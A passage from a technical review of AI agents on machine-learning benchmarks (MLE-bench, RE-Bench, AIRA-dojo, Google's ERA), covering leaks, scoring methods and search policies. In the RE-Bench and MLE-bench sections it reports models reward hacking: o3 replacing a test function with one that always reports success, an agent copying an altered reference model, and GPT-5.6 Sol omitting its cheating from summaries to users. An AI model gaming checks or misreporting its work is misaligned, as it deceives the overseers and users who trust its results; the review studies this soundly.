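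The rewriting did little to disguise the competitions. The one rewritten description that Chan and colleagues print, for a chemistry contest, keeps the original file and column names, and a column called "scalar_coupling_constant" could identify the contest. The agents also won their medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 and struggled with later ones, which fits memorization. Chan and colleagues note that the later competitions are often harder. That may fully explain the pattern, but memorization would produce the same one. The tests of familiarity and rewriting covered only GPT-4o, so they can't rule out memorization in later models.

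### From 17% to 78%

Four entries on the leaderboard give an idea of the climb:

| Date | Agent | Backbone | Hours | Medal rate | Use of leaked test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% | none reported |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 35.1% | none reported |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 61.3% | none reported |
| February 2026 | Disarray | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 77.8% | yes |

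OpenAI's leaderboard lists 17.1% for AIDE, while the paper reports 16.9%. Between AIDE and Disarray, the medal rate rose at every level of difficulty, from 36% to 91% on Low competitions, from 8% to 73% on Medium ones and from 12% to 71% on High ones.

These 61 points can't be credited to the scaffolds alone, because the models also differed. AIDE called one model from 2024, while Disarray called four much stronger ones from three companies. R&D-Agent and MLEvolve had half as much time as the other two. Disarray's developers acknowledge that it used leaked test labels. They have not released its source code, so nobody else can run it with o1-preview to measure how much of the lead would remain.

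Some pairs of entries allow a fairer comparison. R&D-Agent scored 22.4% with o1-preview in 24 hours, 5 points more than AIDE with the same backbone and time. Switching R&D-Agent to GPT-5 added another 13 points, even with half the time limit. Famou-Agent made the largest gain with an unchanged backbone, rising from 43.6% to 59.6% between October and December 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24 hours both times.

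So the scaffold probably matters, perhaps a lot. But developers decide which results to submit, and they can tune a scaffold for months against the same 75 public competitions. The backbone column is also approximate. PiEvolve's entries list Gemini 3 Pro, but some of its modules call GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. To estimate the scaffold's effect reliably, one team would need to run all the scaffolds with the same backbone.

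### Leaks, crowded leaderboards and the missing version 2

OpenAI lists known faults in 11 of the 75 competitions, and four of those 11 leak test answers. In a contest to predict which requests for free pizza succeeded, one field names the person who sent the pizza, if anyone did. In the contests on gesture recognition, smartphone positioning and kidney images, the leaks are in files that come with the test data.

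Four of the 75 competitions are worth 5.3 percentage points. If Disarray exploited only these leaks and would have failed all four competitions without them, its corrected score would be about 72%, still the highest on the leaderboard. The same correction would lower the runner-up, LoongFlow, which is also flagged for leaked labels, from 62.7% to 57.3%, below MLEvolve.

In three more competitions, the top score is almost the same as the median. A medal in these is weak evidence of skill, because the benchmark uses its own test set, and a slightly easier or harder sample could lift a median submission to gold or drop a winning one down the leaderboard. All three are in the Lite set, as are the pizza contest and another with a faulty sample file, so five of the 22 Lite competitions have a known problem. The remaining faults include a chemistry task whose test molecules are missing from a data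 file and a speech task in which the same speakers can appear in both the training and test data.

OpenAI has put off the repairs to avoid invalidating scores already submitted. It plans to release the repairs together as version 2, which it still describes as upcoming, and to add a leaderboard column to distinguish the versions. Until then, new entries to version 1 must include the faulty competitions.

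OpenAI now evaluates its own models on MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 problems introduced in the July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. It keeps the most informative of the old tasks and replaces the saturated ones with competitions from 2025 and 2026. An agent may make up to three submissions and see its test score each time, so it can use the score to guide its search, which the original rules prevented. Percentile ranks replace medals. OpenAI uses a scaffold with extra inference compute to produce a reference set of good solutions, then ranks ordinary solutions by percentile within that set. The score therefore compares a model with other AI output and cannot be converted into a medal rate.

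Leaks also become more of a problem as agents get better at finding them. The UK AI Security Institute's ImpossibleMLEBench rewards cheating by telling a model to aim for impossibly good scores on machine-learning tasks. OpenAI reports in the same system card that GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or omitted its cheating when it summarized a solution for the user, while calling the same strategy cheating in its private reasoning. A leaderboard that depends on developers to report the use of leaked labels may therefore miss cases the developers don't know about.

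### Medical imaging as a test of transfer

A high medal rate on familiar Kaggle tasks might not carry over to other fields. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) tested this with 20 tasks from ten medical-imaging competitions, such as outlining stroke damage in a brain scan or finding diseased teeth in an X-ray. AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent each attempted every task once, using GPT-5. They had 24 hours per task, the official scoring script and an Nvidia H100, a much stronger GPU than MLE-bench's A10.

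Of the 60 runs, 32 scored at the 0th percentile and three more produced no valid result. With failures counted as zero, R&D-Agent's average across all tasks was the 12th percentile, AIDE's was the 9th and ML-Master's was the 5th.

These percentiles compare agents with only the ten best human entrants in each competition, or fewer where the leaderboard was shorter. An agent at the 0th percentile did worse than all of them on every metric, but may still have beaten most of the people who entered. A bronze medal on MLE-bench is a much lower standard, so R&D-Agent's 12% here can't be compared directly with its 35% there.

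The raw scores are less ambiguous. Outlining tasks use the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. On the stroke task, the best human entry scored 0.79, AIDE 0.04, R&D-Agent 0.02 and ML-Master 0.00. On two tasks with microscope slides of tissue, no agent scored above zero. R&D-Agent reached the 50th percentile at rating the quality of CT scans, but that was the only task that asks for a simple table of predictions and no image or annotation files. Part of the trouble seems to be handling large three-dimensional images and unfamiliar file formats. The agents also typically used only 10–20% of the GPU's memory and ran one experiment at a time.

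Kenia and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with the time extended to 72 hours, and the results were mixed. R&D-Agent's average percentile rose from 25 to 33 and ML-Master's from 0 to 14.5, but AIDE's fell from 16.5 to 6. With one run per task, much of this could be noise.

To test whether the agents lacked the specialist's knowledge of what to try, Kenia and colleagues went back to the medical competitions in MLE-bench and gave the agents the first-place teams' reports on their methods, without the code. Ten competitions had such a report, which makes 30 pairs of runs. The score rose in nine pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in five, counting two failures as a tie. Knowing the winning method evidently did not help these agents to build it. The result is also mild evidence against the worry that remembered solutions inflate scores on MLE-bench, at least on difficult tasks. The kidney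 contest with the leaked answers was among the ten, and no agent scored above 0.13 on it, so none can have made much use of the leak.

Kenia and colleagues also swapped the language models behind AIDE and ML-Master on the four tasks, and they call the effect second-order because the agents stayed far behind the experts. The effect was larger than "second-order" suggests on the stroke task, where ML-Master's Dice score went from 0.00 with GPT-5 to 0.46 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.65 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about four-fifths of the best human score. Against ten top teams, however, it rose only from the 0th percentile to the 25th.

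## RE-Bench: agents and human experts under equal time budgets

Kaggle leaderboards show how well people did but not how long they worked. Entrants usually have weeks or months, while an agent on MLE-bench has a day. METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, November 2024) gave human experts and agents the same number of hours on the same seven research-engineering tasks. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The agents were built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, so their scores are now out of date.

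### Seven tasks on one scale

Neev Parikh of METR explained RE-Bench's design in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded in December 2024. METR wanted tasks in which a competent person makes some progress early, nobody reaches the top score in eight hours, and the solution isn't already on the internet. The tasks also had to be cheap enough to repeat. One task needs no GPU, and none needs more than six.

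| Task | What the participant has to do |
|---|---|
| Optimize a Kernel | Make a function run as fast as possible on a GPU |
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Shorten the runtime of a fine-tuning script without changing what it does |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best settings for a large training run from much smaller ones |
| Restricted Architecture | Build a language model without division, exponentiation and other standard operations |
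| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations someone has scrambled |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Train a small model to give better answers, as judged by a larger model |
| Rust CodeContests | Write a scaffold that gets GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust |

Participants start from a program that works but leaves plenty to improve. To put the tasks on one scale, METR normalizes the raw result *x*:

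$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{x - x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{ref}} - x_{\text{start}}}.$$

Here *x*_start is the result of the starting program and *x*_ref is the result of a reference solution, which the task's author typically spent several days on. A score of 0 means no improvement, 1 means as good as the reference, and scores can go above 1. If the reference halves a runtime, cutting it by a quarter scores about 0.5. The early gains are easy by design, so moving from 0.8 to 1 usually takes more skill than moving from 0 to 0.2.

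METR recruited the experts from its professional contacts, PhD programs and its hiring process. It gave them tasks that suited their backgrounds and let them use the web and chatbots. Parikh thought the world's best engineers would score substantially higher than this group.

The agents ran in two scaffolds, AIDE and METR's own Modular. METR adapted AIDE only slightly for the new tasks. Modular runs the backbone model in a simple loop where it can run commands and read files, with no search tree.

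### One long run or sixteen short ones

An agent with eight hours can spend them on one run. It can also make 16 half-hour runs, each from a clean start, and submit the best result. METR's measure for such plans is score@k, the expected score of the best of *k* runs. If METR has *n* runs of a task with scores sorted from the lowest, *s*₁, to the highest, *sₙ*, then averaging over every possible choice of *k* runs gives

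$$\text{score@}k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, s_i.$$

The fraction is the chance that run *i* is the best of the *k* chosen.

As an invented example, suppose a half-hour run scores 0.6 one time in ten and otherwise 0, while an eight-hour run reliably scores 0.3. The average short run scores only 0.06. But 16 short runs fit in the same eight hours, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Since only the best run counts, score@16 is 0.49, well above the long run's 0.3.

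On most RE-Bench tasks, unlike on MLE-bench, the agent can check its actual score while it works, so it can pick the best run itself. The exception is the Scaling Law Experiment, where the score stays hidden. Parikh also pointed out that restarting requires a resettable environment, which many real jobs don't have.

In METR's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the Modular scaffold did best with half-hour runs, while o1-preview with AIDE did best with two-hour runs. An eight-hour budget therefore allowed 16 runs with Claude or four with o1-preview.

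Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows how much a best-of-16 score can depend on a few runs. The company modelled a 32-hour budget as 16 two-hour runs per task. It made 24 runs, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them, and kept the highest score in each sample. If it drew with replacement, as is usual for this method, the single best run appears in about half of the samples and determines their scores.

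METR used the same method for people. No expert worked for more than eight hours, so a human score at 32 hours is the best of four attempts by different experts. With about ten attempts per task, the top scorer is in about 40% of all possible groups of four.

### Where the curves cross

With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

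The agents' fourfold lead at two hours is partly because experts spent much of that time reading about the problem and made little progress, whereas an agent often had code running within minutes. METR took the two-hour human scores from the first part of eight-hour attempts, so the experts were planning for a full day. With only two hours, they would presumably have read less and scored higher.

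The method may also be unfair to people at 32 hours, because one expert with four working days could build on the first day's results, while four separate experts all start from nothing. Restarted agents lose their earlier work too, which Parikh called inefficient. He expected better results from a scaffold that carried lessons between runs.

Agents also cost much less than experts for the same amount of time. An average eight-hour agent run used 29 million input tokens and half a million output tokens, which cost $123, according to figures from the paper that the host of The Cognitive Revolution cited. METR paid an expert about 15 times as much. Including six GPUs at $2 an hour each would add $96 to either bill and reduce the ratio to about nine. A comparison at equal cost would have given the agents many more tries and moved the crossing point in their favor.

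### Fast iteration and local optima

According to Jiang and colleagues, AIDE with o1-preview led for about the first six hours because it writes and tests programs faster than a person. They think the experts then caught up because AIDE's greedy policy can get stuck at a local optimum, a program that no small change improves.

Greedy tree search can't be the whole explanation, because Claude in Modular didn't use it and gained even less from long runs. Parikh blamed the models, which tended to get stuck in loops and keep trying their first approach. He thought context length was not the main limit, since the agents rarely went back to the older output that the scaffold had saved.

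Beyond two hours, METR's curve for AIDE shows the best of several two-hour runs, not the growth of a single tree. Each run starts with new drafts, which are the obvious remedy for a local optimum. Greedy search may well explain why longer AIDE runs were a poor use of the time. But the gap between AIDE and the human experts widens from eight to 32 hours mostly because another fresh run rarely beat the best of the earlier ones.

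The kernel task suited AIDE very well. A kernel is a short, low-level GPU program, and the whole solution fits in the single Python file that AIDE edits. The measured speed shows directly whether a change helped. AIDE with o1-preview wrote a faster kernel than any of the nine experts who tried. This is impressive, though Parikh said the kernel was still some way from the theoretical limit. Jiang and colleagues write that the experts failed to match it "within 64 hours", but this figure pools separate eight-hour attempts.

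On Rust CodeContests, by contrast, AIDE kept making local patches to the same approach. An agent might keep rewording its instructions to GPT-3.5 when a better plan would be to generate 20 programs per problem, test them all and submit one that passes. That plan needs several new parts before it improves the score, but AIDE prompts the model for one small change at a time when improving a solution. Jiang and colleagues report the same weakness on tasks with large codebases and on tasks where an improvement took several steps.

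Jiang and colleagues also judge the overall result more favorably than METR does. They call AIDE "comparable with the top human AI scientists" and list the famous laboratories and universities that the experts came from. METR emphasized the gap between agents and experts that remained at larger budgets. It ranked the agents between roughly the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts' eight-hour scores. METR's description fits the data better, since the experts were a mixed group and the strongest were well ahead of the agents. METR also warned that it had spent little effort tuning the agents and that better scaffolds would probably raise their scores.

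o1-preview did much better in AIDE than in Modular, while Claude did somewhat better in Modular. Parikh tentatively guessed that o1-preview worked better when answering a self-contained question than when acting as an agent, which suited AIDE's prompts. AIDE and Modular differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of tree search.

### What later models did

METR has since released logs of its runs with many newer models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a data page built from those logs, gives the share of runs that METR counted as successes:

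| Backbone | Success rate |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

These are pass-or-fail results for individual runs, so they can't be compared with the normalized scores from 2024. The pass mark also seems high, since o1-preview passed almost nothing despite writing a record kernel.

The tasks separated models well until early 2026. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both passed 35% of the time, far below either Claude Opus model. But Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% of the time, so a better model could barely improve on its score, and stronger models have come out since.

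Normalized scores have no fixed ceiling, so they can still show progress. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports an average of 1.27 for the new model and 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Both are above the reference solutions' score of 1, though the company's November 2025 report used only five of the seven tasks because the other two need internet access. If Gemini 3 Pro's score here came from the best of 16 tries, as in that report, the model could average above 1 and still fail most single runs in METR's logs.

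On Optimize LLM Foundry, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the script's runtime from 300 seconds to 47, while the reference solution takes 94. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human-normalized baseline. The script is twice as fast as the reference, but the formula above gives 1.23 if *x* is the runtime in seconds and 1.60 if *x* is its logarithm.

Very high scores on these tasks need checking, because an agent that can see its score can also tamper with it. Even in 2024, an agent working on the fine-tuning script skipped the training and copied over an altered reference model that would pass the checks. Such cheating was common by 2025. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports cheating in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs (30%), and on one task OpenAI's o3 eventually cheated in every run. In one run of the Rust task, o3 replaced the function that tests the programs with one that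 always reported success. Best-of-k makes the problem worse because, if one run in 16 gets an impossible score by cheating and nobody notices, the method selects that run.

Scores kept climbing with more samples for longer than METR had expected. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a 2026 METR post, joelbkr recalls that the team thought the tasks were far beyond models like o1-preview and that the curves would soon flatten. A single long attempt did typically level off, but a simple scaffold that restarts the agent and keeps the best result would get around that. Stopping after one stalled attempt may therefore underestimate what the same model can do in the same number of hours.

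RE-Bench can't show how today's agents compare with a person who works on one problem for a week, since none of its experts had more than a day. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind METR's original time-horizon estimates were similarly short, taking people eight hours or less, and that METR needs longer ones as models improve.

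## AIRA-dojo: separating the search policy from the operators

RE-Bench couldn't isolate the effect of tree search because its two scaffolds differed in too many other ways. In July 2025 Toledo and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published an experiment testing whether AIDE would gain more from a better search policy or from better operators. Their framework, AIRA-dojo, lets a researcher replace either part on its own while keeping the backbone, the machine and the tasks the same. They tried greedy search, Monte Carlo tree search and evolutionary search, both with AIDE's operators and with a new set of their own.

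### Three search policies

The greedy policy is AIDE's, and in these tests it always debugged a broken candidate when it had one, as on MLE-bench.

Monte Carlo tree search comes from planning and game playing. In the standard version, which *GLIDE* (2026) sets out, the program estimates the value of a new position with a roll-out, a quick simulated run from there to the end. AIRA-dojo has no need of roll-outs, because every node is already a finished program with a score. One round goes as follows:

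1. Start at the root and move to the child with the highest UCT value (the name is short for "upper confidence bounds for trees"). Repeat until reaching a node without children.
2. Apply an operator to that node several times, five by default, to create its children. Debug any child that crashes.
3. Score each child and pass its score up to all its ancestors.

The UCT value of a node *v* with parent *u* is

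$$\text{UCT}(v) = Q(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v) + \varepsilon}}.$$

*N(v)* is the number of scores that have reached *v*, including its own, and *N(u)* is the same count for the parent. *Q(v)* is the average of those scores after the scaffold rescales them so that the worst score seen so far is 0 and the best is 1. The constant *c* sets how strongly the policy favors less-visited branches, and the tiny number *ε* prevents division by zero. When a new score *F* arrives, the scaffold adds 1 to each ancestor's count, then adds *(F − Q)/N* to its average.

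Suppose the root has three drafts, A, B and C, with rescaled scores of 0.80, 0.00 and 0.60. The policy has expanded A into three children that scored 1.00, 0.70 and 0.50. Six scores have passed through the root, and *c* is 0.25, the default in AIRA-dojo.

| Draft | *N* | *Q* | Exploration bonus | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | (0.80 + 1.00 + 0.70 + 0.50)/4 = 0.75 | 0.25 × √(1.79/4) = 0.17 | 0.92 |
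| B | 1 | 0.00 | 0.25 × √(1.79/1) = 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 × √(1.79/1) = 0.33 | 0.93 |

C has the highest UCT value by a small margin, so the search expands it into three children. A greedy policy would have expanded A's best child instead, because it has the highest score in the tree. If C's children score 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40, C's average drops to 0.50 and its UCT value to 0.69. A then has the highest UCT value, 0.94, so the next round descends to A and then to its best child.

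*Q* is an average, but only the best program in a branch counts in the end. A branch with one excellent candidate and four failures can therefore look worse than a branch of five mediocre ones. Setting *c* to 0 removes the exploration bonus, but MCTS still differs from greedy search because it compares averages.

The evolutionary policy keeps a population of fixed size instead of growing a tree from its leaves. It picks parents with probability proportional to their scores, so candidates scoring 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 would have chances of 45%, 30% and 25%. With a fixed probability, it mutates one parent by applying the improving operator. Otherwise it applies crossover, an operator that prompts the backbone to combine the useful parts of two candidates into a new one. The offspring then replace the weakest members of the population. Crossover can carry a good idea directly from one branch to another,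 which AIDE has no direct way to do.

Language models let such operators make much better-informed edits than the random ones of older evolutionary systems. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) describes several designs, including FunSearch and EoH. FunSearch shows the model programs ordered from worst to best and prompts it to continue the trend. EoH uses separate prompts for changing a program's structure and its parameters.

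### What the new operators changed

AIDE prompts the model for a simple first draft and then for one small change at a time. AIRA's operators prompt for larger changes as a candidate accumulates children. If the candidate has fewer than two, the prompt specifies a minimal, low-risk tweak, such as a new column or a different setting. If it has two or three, the prompt specifies a moderate upgrade, perhaps a small ensemble, and if it has five or more, a substantial change. The published rule doesn't cover exactly four. The same scale applies to drafts, so the first ones are plain baselines and later ones may use specialized models.

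The AIRA operators also change which earlier candidates appear in the backbone's prompt. AIDE includes a summary of every working candidate in the tree. When drafting or improving, the AIRA operators include only the siblings, meaning the earlier children of the same parent, and instruct the backbone to produce something different from them. This keeps the prompt short and is meant to stop the model from proposing the same idea repeatedly, but it leaves out what worked in other branches. When debugging, the prompt includes all earlier repairs in the chain, so the backbone is less likely to undo one fix with the next and then put it back.

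The prompts also tell reasoning models to think through the problem first, which roughly doubled the number of tokens the backbone generated per operator. They require five-fold cross-validation, in which a program splits the training data into five parts, trains five times with a different part held out each time, and averages the scores on the held-out parts. They also include practical warnings, for example about library arguments that no longer work.

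Toledo and colleagues tested these changes together, so it isn't clear which of them helped. It's doubtful that the new memory did, since turning off AIDE's memory barely changed its medal rate. There is some support for the memory's aim of making ideas more diverse. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a study by Audran-Reiss, a member of Toledo's team, and colleagues, which found that more diverse ideas predict better results on MLE-bench. But the extra thinking may have helped as much as the diversity.

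The rising demands also make the operators harder to separate from the policy. A greedy policy returns to its best candidate until something beats it, so after five failed improvements, the AIRA prompt calls for a substantial change. This gives the agent a way out of a local optimum, which AIDE lacks. MCTS creates five children per node and then moves on to other leaves, so if the code follows the published rule, it never reaches the most ambitious prompt. The greedy and MCTS agents thus differ in the prompts they use as well as in how they choose a parent.

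### Tasks, machines and results

The experiment used the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite. Each run had 24 hours, an Nvidia H200 GPU, 24 processor cores and 100 GB of memory, and no single program could run for more than four hours. The agents mainly used DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the team could host itself, with 20 runs per competition. They also used OpenAI's o3, with ten. GPT-4o extracted the validation scores from the programs' output.

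With AIDE's operators, the choice of search policy made almost no difference. Toledo and colleagues ran MCTS with *c* at 0, 0.25 and 0.75, and the medal rates differed only marginally from one another and from greedy search's. Evolutionary search with these operators did not improve on greedy search either.

They then paired all three policies with the new operators. The best pairing was MCTS with the AIRA operators, and the abstract, which Toledo and colleagues kept for the version at the NeurIPS conference, puts the improvement at 39.6% to 47.7%. The detailed results give slightly different figures and allow a breakdown:

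| Change | Held constant | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the original MLE-bench runs to AIRA-dojo | AIDE, o1-preview | 35.2% → 45.9% |
| From AIDE's operators to AIRA's | greedy search, DeepSeek R1 | 39.8% → 45.5% |
| From greedy search to MCTS | AIRA's operators, DeepSeek R1 | 45.5% → 47% |

About four-fifths of the gain over AIDE came from the operators. A medal rate near 45% from 440 runs has a standard error of at most 2.4 points, so the difference between two such rates has a standard error of at most 3.4 points. (The true standard errors are smaller because every agent faced the same competitions.) The 5.7-point gain from the operators is therefore probably real, while the 1.5-point gain from MCTS could easily be due to chance.

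Other results also make the advantage of MCTS look fragile. With R1, the greedy agent had a gold medal rate of 27%, against 26% for MCTS. With o3, the gold rate was 2.2 points higher for MCTS, but the overall medal rates were about the same. The ranking also depended on how long the agents ran. They were roughly level at ten hours and diverged only after 19. In a 90-hour repeat with ten runs per competition, greedy search and MCTS with the new operators improved at a similar pace until about hour 50. MCTS then got worse, while greedy search rose to about 53% before it also declined. AIDE had stopped improving long before.

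Toledo and colleagues conclude that better search policies improve results once the operators are good enough. Their data support the part about operators but don't show that the policy matters with either set of operators.

The largest effect in the table came from the environment rather than from search. Moving AIDE to AIRA-dojo with the same backbone added 10.7 points. The new environment had a much faster GPU, came with machine-learning software already installed and let the agent install more, but nobody has measured the effects of these changes separately. The backbone also mattered. Inside AIRA-dojo, AIDE did better with o1-preview than with the newer o3. Such differences may account for all of a five-point gap between two leaderboard entries.

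An agent's ranking may also be due to too few runs. Toledo and colleagues drew smaller samples from their results and found that the ranking of the agents could easily change. They recommend at least ten runs per competition, and preferably 20, while MLE-bench recommends three. For a fixed budget, they prefer ten runs on 22 competitions to three on all 75.

In a later version of AIRA-dojo, the greedy agent with o3 raised the medal rate to 55% on Lite and to 31.6% on the full benchmark.

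### Choosing by the test score

All these agents submit the candidate with the best validation score. To find out how much the generalization gap costs them, Toledo and colleagues compared three set-ups:

- The validation score guides the search and picks the final candidate, as in normal use.
- The validation score guides the search, but the test score picks the final candidate. This is oracle selection.
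- The test score does both.

Oracle selection raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent, which is more than any gain from the operators or the policies. The search had often produced a medal-winning program, but the agent submitted a different one.

Letting the test score guide the search as well helped some agents much more than others. The total gain over normal use was 9.4 points for MCTS, 12.4 for evolutionary search, 15 for greedy search with the AIRA operators and 16.6 for AIDE. Choosing the right candidate at the end was enough to recover the whole gain for MCTS and evolutionary search, but only a little over 60% of it for the greedy agents. The rest presumably came from the search itself, because a greedy policy that follows a lucky score uses all its later steps on the wrong program, while the other policies divide theirs among several programs.

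The 9 to 13 points are an upper bound on the gain from a better selection rule, because the oracle picks the candidate with the best test score, which is partly luck. Among equally good programs, it would sometimes find one that landed just above the medal line by chance. A more practical remedy is to submit several candidates. When Toledo and colleagues counted the best result among the three candidates with the highest validation scores, performance rose by about 10%. Those three usually did better than three chosen at random, so the validation score carries some information.

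The gap also grew over time. During AIDE's 24-hour runs, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising, while the real rate levelled off and fell slightly. The AIRA operators had a smaller gap than AIDE after a day, but it became about as large as AIDE's in the 90-hour runs. Toledo and colleagues called this overfitting, meaning that the search adapts to quirks of the validation data. Another possible explanation is that the validation scores themselves were unreliable, which would also affect the result on policies.

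### Did noisy scores hide the effect of the policy?

Later work often treats the experiment's result as settled. *ScienceFlow* (2026), for example, reports that advanced policies bring marginal benefits under AIDE's operators and that the operators are a key bottleneck. But in *AIRA2* (March 2026), Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, a group that includes several of the original researchers, called the finding "confounded by evaluation noise".

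A search policy relies almost entirely on candidates' scores, and in AIRA-dojo every candidate computes its own. One program may shuffle its five folds differently from another, or contain a bug that makes its score perfect. Suppose two programs have true accuracies of 0.85 and 0.84, and each measures itself on a different 1,000 rows. The worse program will score higher about 26% of the time. If the noise is much larger than the differences between candidates, every policy chooses nearly at random, and all will perform about the same.

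If noise had been hiding an advantage of MCTS, that advantage should appear in the test-score experiment, where the search is guided by the test score and so has no noise relative to the final grade. Adding the gains to the normal medal rates gives about 56% for MCTS and 60% for greedy search, both with the AIRA operators. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is in the opposite direction from what the noise explanation predicts. Noise hurt greedy search the most, so it should also gain the most from cleaner scores. This check is only partial because the original null result was for AIDE's operators, and with those Toledo and colleagues ran the test only for greedy search.

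Small trees could also produce a null result. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent running one experiment at a time can test only one to 20 candidates a day on heavy tasks. At five children per round, 20 candidates make four rounds. The first round produces the drafts, so MCTS chooses a branch only three times. Many Lite competitions are small enough to allow much larger trees, but on the slow ones the policy has little chance to affect the result.

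The medal rate is also a coarse measure. On the full benchmark, the greedy agent with o3 won a medal in every attempt at two of the 15 High competitions and in no attempt at nine. A better policy could not have raised the medal rate on those two, and on the nine it would have raised the rate only by reaching at least bronze.

Search policies can perform differently under other conditions. *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* compared four of them on 12 tasks in which the score is the measured performance of a program, such as a routine for blurring images. Each policy had 500 evaluations, the same backbone and three runs per task. The results were nearly the same on tasks with little room for improvement but differed clearly on harder ones, and no policy was best on every task. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates and extends them all, often improved fastest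 at the start. Evolutionary search did best where edits frequently crashed the program, since its population still contains working candidates after a few edits fail. If the best policy depends on the task, an average over 22 competitions can show no difference even though the choice matters in many of them. The 12 tasks had both less noisy scores and more evaluations than most AIRA-dojo runs, so the study doesn't show which of the two explains the different result.

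Brilliantov and colleagues revisited the question in October 2026 with a coding agent as the operator, on 29 MLE-bench competitions. They compared greedy search, a rule similar to UCT, a policy that always continues from the latest candidate, and one that starts afresh each time. The largest difference between any two was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6. The null result therefore held with a much stronger operator, although the interval does not rule out a useful effect. The agents still reported their own validation scores, and one step could take up to six of the 24 hours, so noise and small trees could again explain the null result. *FML-bench*, a controlled comparison from May 2026, likewise found a simple greedy agent close behind the best tree search.

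Noise alone doesn't convincingly explain the null result, but the experiment doesn't establish that search policies are unimportant in general. Its agents scored their own work and, on slow tasks, tried only a handful of programs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues later fixed the data splits and hid the labels, which would have allowed a cleaner test, but they used that set-up to compare evolutionary search with independent attempts and did not rerun greedy search against MCTS.

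## Google's tree search for scientific software

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, September 2025) describes a Google system that runs hundreds of programs per search. The researchers developed it on Kaggle competitions and then applied it to six research problems in fields such as genomics, public health and neuroscience. On the scientific tasks, the researchers supply the grading code, whereas programs in AIRA-dojo computed their own scores. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in May 2026, and Google named the system Empirical Research Assistance (ERA).

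### Scorable tasks

A task is scorable if a computer can run a program on it and return a number that measures the program's quality. Numerical integration is a simple example. The team collected 38 integrals with known answers that a standard Python routine gets wrong. They used 19 to guide the search, with a score based on relative error, and held back the other 19. The final program got 17 of the held-back integrals right to within 3%.

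Researchers working on an open question may have to invent the score that a published benchmark would provide. In a later project, the team wanted an exact formula for the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, which are hypothetical defects in space. They scored each proposed formula by how closely it matched a high-precision numerical calculation at random parameter values. The search found six ways to derive an exact solution.

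### Choosing the next program

ERA has one operator, while AIDE has three. The prompt contains the task description and an earlier program with its score and output, and the backbone model writes a new version. All the main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, since the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro brought only modest gains.

To choose which program to extend, ERA computes a value for every program *u* in the tree *T* and takes the highest:

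$$\text{rank}(u) + c \cdot \frac{1}{|T|} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + V(u)}.$$

The first term is the program's rank by score. *V(u)*, the visit count, is one plus the number of the program's descendants, *N* is the sum of all the visit counts, and |*T*| is the number of programs. The constant *c* sets the weight on exploration, and the team used 1 throughout. This rule compares all programs at once, using each program's own score, whereas UCT descends from the root and averages the scores in each branch. Using ranks allows the same *c* to work for tasks scored in different units, but discards the size of the gaps between scores.

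In a hypothetical tree of 101 programs, with ranks spaced evenly from 0 to 1 and 1,632 visits in total, the exploration term is 0.40/(1 + *V*).

| Program | Rank | Visits | Exploration term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the best | 1.00 | 19 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| B, the tenth best | 0.91 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| C, in the middle | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Greedy search would extend A again, but ERA extends B. If B's next two children fail, B's value drops to 1.01 and A is ahead again.

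Aygün and colleagues write that the search can branch from any earlier program, but weak programs have little chance of being selected. The exploration term in this example never exceeds 0.20, so only the top 18 or so programs can compete with A. In a tree of 1,000 programs with the same average depth, its maximum would be about 0.06. ERA therefore behaves like a greedy search that rotates among the highest-scoring programs, and a promising approach with a mediocre first score can still be passed over.

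### Ideas from papers and from other programs

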